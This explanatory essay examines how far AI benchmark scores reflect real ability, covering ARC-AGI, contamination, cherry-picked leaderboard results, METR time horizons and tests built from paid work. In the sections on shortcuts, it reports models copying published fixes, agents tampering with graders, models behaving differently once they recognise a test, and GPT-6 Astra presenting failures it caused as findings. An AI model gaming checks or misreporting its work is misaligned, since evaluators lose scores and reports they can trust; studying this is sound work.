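GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The run in which it scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in that test set. The foundation paid its human players between about $13 and $21 a game. Because the benchmark counts only moves, not the reasoning between them, a model can match people on it while using far more computing and money. Longer reasoning sometimes reduced the total cost, though. In the standard set-up, Astra's highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, while the medium setting scored 38.6% and cost $48,090 because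 the model took more moves.

### Reading a high score

Chollet suggested in 2019 that a system with human-level results on the first ARC puzzles could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called the idea highly speculative. When o3 did well, he saw an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had lacked. In 2026 the foundation took a narrower view, arguing in its paper that reasoning models work well where they already know the subject and where an exact check can show them whether an answer is right, whereas people's reasoning isn't tied to their knowledge in this way.

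ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but not AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. Adding another test is consistent with what the foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. On that definition, the series should end when its designers can no longer find things that people learn more efficiently than models do.

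There is also a good case that these results show general reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says the games, like real tasks, require an agent to cope with novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt. Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of them. Memorised moves wouldn't produce this behaviour, which would be useful well beyond games.

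A narrow system can also get a good score on ARC puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger got 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that contains no neural network. Vakde's model learned from about 1,000 puzzles, so on Chollet's measure it may be more efficient at learning to solve them than a language model trained on trillions of words. But neither system can hold a conversation, and a high score is evidence of generality only for a system that can do many other things.

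Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that models with higher ARC scores weren't consistently better at practical language tasks or on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. They propose measuring generality directly, as average performance across many tasks, without assuming that an inner "intelligence" produces it. LMArena votes partly reflect style, so a mismatch with ARC isn't strong evidence that ARC fails to measure reasoning. But Dhar and colleagues are right that somebody has to show what ARC scores predict. Chollet listed the lack of such evidence among the benchmark's weaknesses in 2019.

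### When novelty becomes practice

The most serious worry about high ARC scores is that models have practised on similar puzzles. Chollet wanted tasks for which developers couldn't easily generate more data, and believed that ARC's hand-made puzzles met this condition. This is less true now that models can write puzzles themselves. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains that a developer can ask a model to invent puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. The private puzzles stay secret, but they are no longer very different from what the model has seen. In Chollet's formula, E goes up and G goes down, so the same score shows less intelligence.

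The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is a line of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC uses the same colours for those numbers, and the prompt had mentioned neither the colour code nor the benchmark. This is convincing evidence that the model had seen ARC material, which has been public since 2019. It is much weaker evidence that the model was trained on millions of similar tasks, and it doesn't show how much any such training raised its score.

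ARC-AGI-3 makes only 25 of its 135 games public, which limits how well developers can prepare models for the rest. The public games are easier than the private ones and don't cover all the same mechanics. The designers also compared games with each other, and treated two as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The main leaderboard tries to exclude systems specially prepared for the benchmark, but the ARC Prize Foundation can't see what companies train on.

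Competition entrants disclose more about their preparation. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that used an open model and scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. As it played, it saved confirmed rules, reusable scripts and rejected guesses to files. Its training did not include the test games, but Frieder credits many design and training choices made for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, so the result reflects human ingenuity as well as the model's ability to learn.

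A score can still be meaningful after a model has practiced. Training on thousands of games might teach a model to form guesses, test them with little effort and keep notes, which is much more useful than knowing the answers. Testing the model on tasks that don't look like games would show how far these habits extend.

### Invented languages

In one such test, from *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of invented languages that combine rare features with ones no known language has. The prompts contained no example sentences. If a description said, for instance, that every noun is spelled backwards, the correct answer would be a string of letters that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so a model that only reproduced familiar word patterns should get it wrong.

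The study challenged a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, which holds that language models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. It used GPT-4o, Qwen with its reasoning mode on and off, OLMo, and a version of Llama not trained to follow instructions. Each model gave 50 answers per rule. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

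One clear success refutes the claim that models can never do this, so the study is strong evidence against that version of the parrot view. Zimmerman and colleagues don't claim that the models understand language as people do. The models struggled with the harder rules, but they were far from the strongest available in September 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems. Following a written rule is also easier in one respect than solving ARC tasks, where the model has to discover the rule.

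### Problems without known answers

Another approach is to use questions written after a model's training ended. A new exam can't have been in the training data, but it may closely resemble twenty years of earlier exams. In Chollet's terms, G can still be low even though the items are new.

Open mathematical problems give a stronger guarantee, because a model can't have memorised a solution that no one has found. The unlikely exception is an unnoticed proof in its training data. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved one such problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that if no single line holds two parts of a network together, there is a set of closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. Later that year, OpenAI produced a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids pushed by an outside force, and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude,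 produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

These results show that models can do more than repeat or lightly edit answers they have seen. They are less informative about efficiency, because a model has been trained on most of what mathematicians have published and may use an enormous amount of computing on such a problem, so P is large even if G is large too. A list of solved problems, like other selected successes, also doesn't give a success rate. When a mathematician works with the model, as Alpöge did, it can be hard to say how much each contributed.

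Mathematics also has the two features that the ARC Prize Foundation thinks reasoning models depend on, a large written literature and exact checks. Solving open problems is therefore compatible with the foundation's view that models remain tied to what they know. But in the same paper, in the spring of 2026, the foundation also judged paradigm-shifting innovation to be well beyond what machines could do. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November makes that judgment harder to defend, at least in mathematics.

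GPT-5.6 Sol settled a famous conjecture but scored 7.8% on games that many people finish in minutes, so testing a model on only one kind of new task can be misleading. Someone who saw only the game score would have badly underestimated the model's mathematics, while the conjecture alone would probably have led them to overestimate how well it could explore an unfamiliar game. Part of the low score came from the memory settings, so even a failure on a new task needs checking before anyone treats it as a missing ability.

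### New to the model

Because training data is secret, it is hard to choose an unusual benchmark or to confirm that a task is new to a model. How much this matters depends on the test. Private tests mostly keep exact copies of their questions out of the training data, although a company's servers receive the questions when its model takes the test. Secrecy hardly matters for open problems, because there was no answer for the training data to include.

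The objection is strongest when a model could have trained on tasks that closely resemble the test. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Either a more general model or months of training on similar games could explain the rise, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Publishing a model's training data would not fully settle whether a task is new to it. Researchers can search OLMo's public training data for an invented language, but they would still have to decide how similar a text must be before the task stops being new, because novelty is a matter of degree. Chollet defines an exact measure of novelty, but it can't be computed.

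Release dates are easier to check than training data. If designers invent a new kind of task after a model's release, the model's developers can't have trained that version on similar tasks. A benchmark's first results are therefore the least affected by such training. Apart from a few games previewed in 2025, ARC-AGI-3's first results were the scores below 1%, although the Duke result shows that these partly reflected the set-up. *On the Measure of Intelligence* proposes taking a system trained on one game, having an independent referee create variants with different rules, and measuring how much practice the system needs to master each one. This would measure learning directly, and a developer would gain much less from having practised on the original game.

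## How scores can rise without the ability

Few benchmarks use tasks invented after a model's release. Most have public questions, a known format and automatic grading, so a score can rise while the ability people think it measures stays the same. The best measurements of this come from coding benchmarks, because researchers can read the record of what an agent did.

Of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro matter most here. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real bugs in open-source Python projects. The agent gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its changes pass tests it can't see. SWE-Bench Pro works in much the same way, but its 731 public tasks often need larger changes.

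### Test questions in the training data

Contamination can happen by accident. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), web crawlers can collect a benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Datasets for teaching models to follow instructions can also contain similar questions. Some developers add test items on purpose. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites Meta's finding that more than 16% of MMLU's questions were contaminated for Llama 2. It also cites experiments in which larger models gained more from contamination than smaller ones.

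*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave a 7-billion-parameter model extra training on three copies of six whole benchmarks, along with 10,000 ordinary examples. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 ordinary examples. Seeing the tests in advance still helped less than training on 1.2 million ordinary examples, which produced an average of 61.2%.

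Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data for test questions, so they look for signs in its scores that it trained on them. One method is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and compare the scores. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of roughly a thousand problems in the style of GSM8K. Some model families scored several points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little difference.

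Another method is to alter the original questions. Researchers at Apple did this in GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, by turning GSM8K problems into templates and varying the names and numbers. Scores fell when only the numbers changed, and fell by up to 65% when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. An irrelevant remark can mislead people too, so the larger drop is better evidence of fragile reasoning than of memorised answers.

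Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, applied the second method to newer models on SWE-bench Verified. They disguised each project without changing what it did. For example, a class called QuerySet could become LedgerSuite everywhere the agent looked. They also reordered the code, rewrote parts of it and reworded the bug reports.

| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
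| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points, but only on 300 tasks chosen because they showed the strongest signs of contamination. Renaming lowered scores the most, while rewording the bug reports barely lowered them.

Good names help any programmer, so the disguise may simply have made the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise, which suggests that memory explains the earlier drop. But with so few solved, a proportional drop would have been only four or five tasks, and chance variation could have masked it. The unhelpful names could therefore still account for some of the earlier drop.

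OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models remember these tasks. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reproduced details of the original fixes from memory, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting that its description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included the software version that had introduced that setting.

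### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard also known as LMArena, let a few companies do this. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.)

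Every measured score includes some luck, so the best of several scores is probably a lucky one. Suppose a developer submits n equally good versions, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of s. The best score will exceed their true score by s × Eₙ on average, where Eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Eₙ is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27.

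The Arena's margins of error for the test models in the study were about 20 points either way, which makes s about 10. The last two columns of the table assume that the versions also differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 20:

| Versions tested | Gain if all are equally good | Gain if they differ | Part of that due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 34 | 7 |
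| 27 | 20 | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | 25 | 56 | 11 |

The gain grows more slowly with each added version. When the versions differ, most of the gain is real, in the sense that voters do prefer the chosen version. It is still unfair to a competitor who could submit only one.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Their simulation is harder to use because they report a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, the first gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65. The first fits better with the 38-point gap between the two real versions, although a single pair is weak evidence.

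On the usual Elo scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes. Selection can therefore determine which of several closely matched models ranks first, but it can't make a weak model look like a leading one.

### Practising for the test

Practice on similar tasks can also raise scores on ordinary benchmarks, as it may have done on ARC-AGI. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on different mixtures of data, keeping the total amount fixed. When they raised the share of Arena conversations from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

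Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched part of Olmo 3's public training data for examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of programming-contest problems. Developers usually remove test items by searching for matching text, but the best single method the researchers tried caught only 6.5% of the duplicates.

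One of these duplicates is a program that flattens a nested list. This is a standard exercise in programming courses, so it is hard to say whether training on it counts as exposure to the test or just as learning the subject.

Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles, into two halves. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 training examples with reworded versions of questions from one half. This raised accuracy on the other half by 10 to 11 points in three models, compared with the same training without the reworded questions. The models hadn't seen duplicates of questions in that half, so they had learned something about the type of puzzle. For Olmo 3, though, part of the difference arose because the comparison model got worse during training.

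It is less clear whether such gains stay within one benchmark. Olmo 3's scores on a second set of mysteries hardly changed, but they were already close to chance. In a separate experiment, training on reworded MBPP problems raised its HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, so at least some practice carried over to another test.

Models can also score higher by getting used to the answer format. On MMLU, a model might know an answer but be poor at matching it to the right letter. Practice with lettered options fixes this and makes the score a more accurate measure of what the model knows, but comparing that model with one that hasn't had the practice is misleading. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call such practice "training on the test task" and suggest giving every model the same practice before testing it.

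### Passing the checker without doing the task

An agent can sometimes satisfy an automatic checker without doing the work, because the checker looks at the result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an AI system to search ten popular agent benchmarks for such weaknesses. The system found 219 flaws across the ten and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The most damaging flaws typically let the agent interfere with the grading or alter results that the grader relied on.

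That audit shows what is possible but doesn't measure what models do in ordinary tests. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined ordinary runs for Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. In 63% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 passed, the model had found the published fix instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked access to the web and the project's history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

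The model could apparently have solved most of the tasks it looked up. Those tasks accounted for about 55 points of its original score, but the score fell by only 14. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A leading model copied the published solution on 351 tasks, and it still passed 237 of them after the researchers blocked the site it had copied from. A copied answer is poor evidence of ability, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't have solved the task.

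Shortcut use rose in newer models, then fell. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had AI judges review 3,810 passing runs and counted a task if any passing attempt showed clear evidence of a deliberate shortcut. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of tasks counted this way rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

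The fall may not mean that the newest models are more honest. The test set-ups differed, and in some of them the models may have been unable to access the published fix. A model that stops using a shortcut may also fail the task, which removes it from the count. Luo and colleagues found, however, that this explained only about 7 points of the drop between the two Fable models.

A model's benchmark score can rise during training without its ability improving. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how one of the AI company Poolside's models gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump, and they found that it was retrieving the reference solutions.

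Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key usually lower the scores of good models. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites an average error rate of 3.3% across ten common datasets. At that rate, a model that answered everything correctly would score 96.7%, and a higher score would be suspicious.

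Coding tests can have a much lower ceiling. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its older models had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task. The faulty tasks made up about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved honestly, the ceiling would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

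Faults in a benchmark can also raise scores, for instance when tests check too little and accept an incomplete fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken. Human reviewers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in an AI-assisted review.

Benchmark errors can change how models rank if they affect some models more than others. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier work in which errors could lead people to pick the weaker model.

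Wrong labels in an answer key also help detect contamination. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical model of benchmark results to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others. One model that developers use to judge answers agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, while similar models agreed with them 38% of the time. Training on the answer key would explain this gap, but greater ability wouldn't.

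### Defences

Keeping questions private is the most obvious protection against contamination. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, has a public leaderboard but keeps its test secret because contamination can't be undone. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted tests can leak over time, for example when one model is trained on another's outputs. Secrecy also makes errors in a test harder to find. Outside engineers could check SWE-Bench Pro only because its tasks were public.

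Benchmarks can also replace their questions regularly, as *MMBench-Live* does. This limits memorisation, but each new batch may be small, like the 110 recent tasks that left Chen and colleagues' result uncertain. Singh and colleagues recommend countering selective publication by banning the withdrawal of scores and limiting private versions, for example to three per company. Scoring the chosen version again with new votes would remove the part of its lead that came from luck.

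Repairing a checker once often isn't enough. After one round of repairs, Wang and colleagues' original attacks mostly stopped working. But when they ran their system again, it found new attacks, and the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. Further rounds brought the share below 10% in all four, and to zero in two. These four had sounder designs to begin with, with features such as a clear separation between agent and grader.

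Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro more thoroughly. Engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspect tasks, and the team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Whenever they corrected an instruction after a review, a second engineer had to solve the task using only the new text. The new version blocks web access while the agent works and grades its changes in a fresh copy of the project. These measures cannot prevent a model from reproducing a fix memorized from its training data.

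### Effects on rankings and trends

Cursor's before-and-after results show how much closing off the answers can change a comparison. Jain lists 18 model settings on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. Four of them show the range:

| Model and setting | Open access | Rank | Answers closed off | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 9 | 71.6% | 18 |
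| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 11 | 74.4% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 15 | 76.1% | 8 |

The leader stayed first, but the rankings below it, where many scores were close together, changed a lot. The gap between first and last shrank from 16 points to 10. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 fell from 14.8 points to 6.0, so about 60% of the apparent improvement between those two models disappeared. A company ran this study itself, although its own model came out worst.

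Inflated scores can also hide progress. If Fable 5 passed many tasks by using shortcuts and Fable 5.1 passed few that way, the difference between their raw scores would understate how much the newer model had improved.

The long-term rise is much larger than the known distortions. OpenAI reports that leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the original SWE-Bench Pro in eight months. Subtracting both the largest drop from blocking access to the answers (20.7 points) and the largest drop from disguising the code (14.4 points) leaves about 45%, still nearly twice the starting score. This is only a rough check, because the drops come from different models and benchmarks. It probably understates the rise, since it takes nothing off the starting score.

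Scores on the repaired version are higher still. Dan and colleagues found that 11 systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4% with lookups blocked. Memorisation could have raised those scores, since the public fixes are older than the models. Differences of a point or two at the top of that range are very weak evidence of a difference in ability, but the same systems ranged from 52.9% to 98.0% on a subset of 51 hard tasks.

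## Whether benchmark scores predict performance at real work

An employer choosing a model cares more about whether it can do the company's work than about its benchmark scores. Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts an outcome that matters outside the test. Psychologists measure a hiring test's criterion validity by comparing applicants' scores with how well they later do the job, and a test can predict this well without resembling the job.

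Showing that benchmark scores predict scores on other benchmarks doesn't show that they predict performance at real work. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) summarised the results of 38 models by their first principal component and used it to predict scores on a benchmark they had left out. The predictions were fairly accurate, with a typical error of about 7 percentage points, but tests may share features that real work lacks, such as clear instructions and a quick way to mark the answer.

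Even a score that predicts work well overall can be a poor guide to choosing among the best models. Suppose that scores and job performance correlate at r = 0.8 across all the models of the past few years, and that the leading models' scores are only a quarter as spread out (u = 0.25). If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation among the leading models is

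ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

This comes to about 0.32. The same score could show quite reliably that this year's models are better at real work than those of 2024, but be little help in choosing which of this year's models to buy.

### Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders scored the output by hand, using a rubric of the criteria they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

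*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the results for six models in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Their scores on the company's capability index were also close, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models that now topped the index, again with four others. The two roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

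Models may be earning the easier rubric points, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the job is automated. In the October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Most of the steps might have been fine, but the conclusion would have misled anyone who relied on it.

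In November, models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also chose their own output over better human work. The last failure may matter most, since a model that can't pick the better of two versions will have trouble improving a draft.

No model met the standard on any task, but this is weaker evidence of the models' limits than it seems. Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and the company now partly automates that step. If staff keep removing the tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always seem too hard for models.

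Tasks based on other people's work can also produce a different ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite being weak at software engineering. Fable 5.2's 17-point lead is therefore good evidence about the kind of work Epoch AI does, but much weaker evidence about work in general.

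### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, expresses test results in a unit that employers already use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. An agent then attempts each task six times. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t is a logistic curve, which can be written as

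p(t) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a made-up horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 20 minutes | 95% |
| 3 minutes | 99% |

An employer who needs 95% reliability should therefore consider this model suitable for 20-minute tasks. The estimates in the bottom rows are uncertain because METR would need many more tasks to measure success rates that high.

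The 50% success rate that defines a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and its success rate on a single task can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. If the horizon has doubled every four months since Opus 4.6, the best models would be near 70 hours in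 December 2026, but the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 alone gives this extrapolation a range of 30 to 370 hours.

The main difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people 8 hours or more. With so few long tasks, the results depend a good deal on choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20%.

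The human completion times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of improvement is better established than the current level.

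Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight-line link between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI with a flexible curve. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

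METR mostly uses automatic graders, which can miss faults that people would catch. In August 2025, METR published a comparison of automatic and human grading on 18 tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to use as it stood. The problems included missing tests, missing documentation and poor formatting. The model is old and the sample is tiny, so the exact figures don't carry over to current models. But METR warns that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work.

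### Office tasks and freelance projects

Two benchmarks built from paid work give very different impressions. GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's output with a professional's and say which they prefer. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied in 70.9% of comparisons.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results:

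| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

GPT-5.2 matched professionals in most GDPval comparisons but on only one in forty freelance projects. The gap probably comes from the kind of work rather than the pass mark, since both benchmarks compare AI work with a professional's. GDPval tasks come with the necessary instructions and files, and most require a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Freelance clients want things like animated advertisements, 3D models and floor plans, for which an agent has to operate specialised software and get several files right at once.

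One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. Someone who looked only at the picture might well have accepted the work.

An automated judge often made this kind of mistake. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs calibrated the judge on earlier models. It then rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as acceptable, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did (a rank correlation of 0.90). OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval also agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agree with each other.

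The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% partly reflects better conditions. In the newer tests, agents had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. The gap of five projects between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be chance, but Fable 5's lead is less likely to be. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the best rate today may be higher.

Time horizons don't work for these projects because success rates didn't fall as the projects took people longer. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A 16-hour horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do two days of work in any remote job.

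### Better agreement, and a case in between

Forecasting contests are nearly the same as real forecasting work. The questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't leak, and forecasts are scored against what happens. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in spring 2025. A bank that needs probabilities for well-defined events can treat these results as almost direct evidence of how well AI would do that job, but someone still has to decide which events are worth asking about.

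Formal verification is similar because a proof that passes the checker is the finished product, with no further question of whether it would work in practice. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. But each proof covers only the stated property. For one library, the proof rules out memory crashes in single-threaded test programs on inputs up to a set size.

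A randomised trial is the most direct way to find out whether a better model helps people work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Random assignment makes it unlikely that this difference arose because more skilled people chose the better model. But the pilot covered only one task, and its goal, a shorter running time, is much easier to measure than the goals of most research.

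*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared Microsoft's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests, which is much closer to medical practice than answering multiple-choice questions. On very hard published cases, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. These large differences make it likely that the system would be useful as a second opinion. But simulated patients don't leave out symptoms, refuse tests or get worse after a wrong treatment the way real ones do, and the study didn't measure whether anyone's health improved.

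### From clean tasks to messy ones

Some of the best evidence on ordinary work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how the company's researchers use coding agents. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate on delegated tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate, so better models don't necessarily explain the whole rise.

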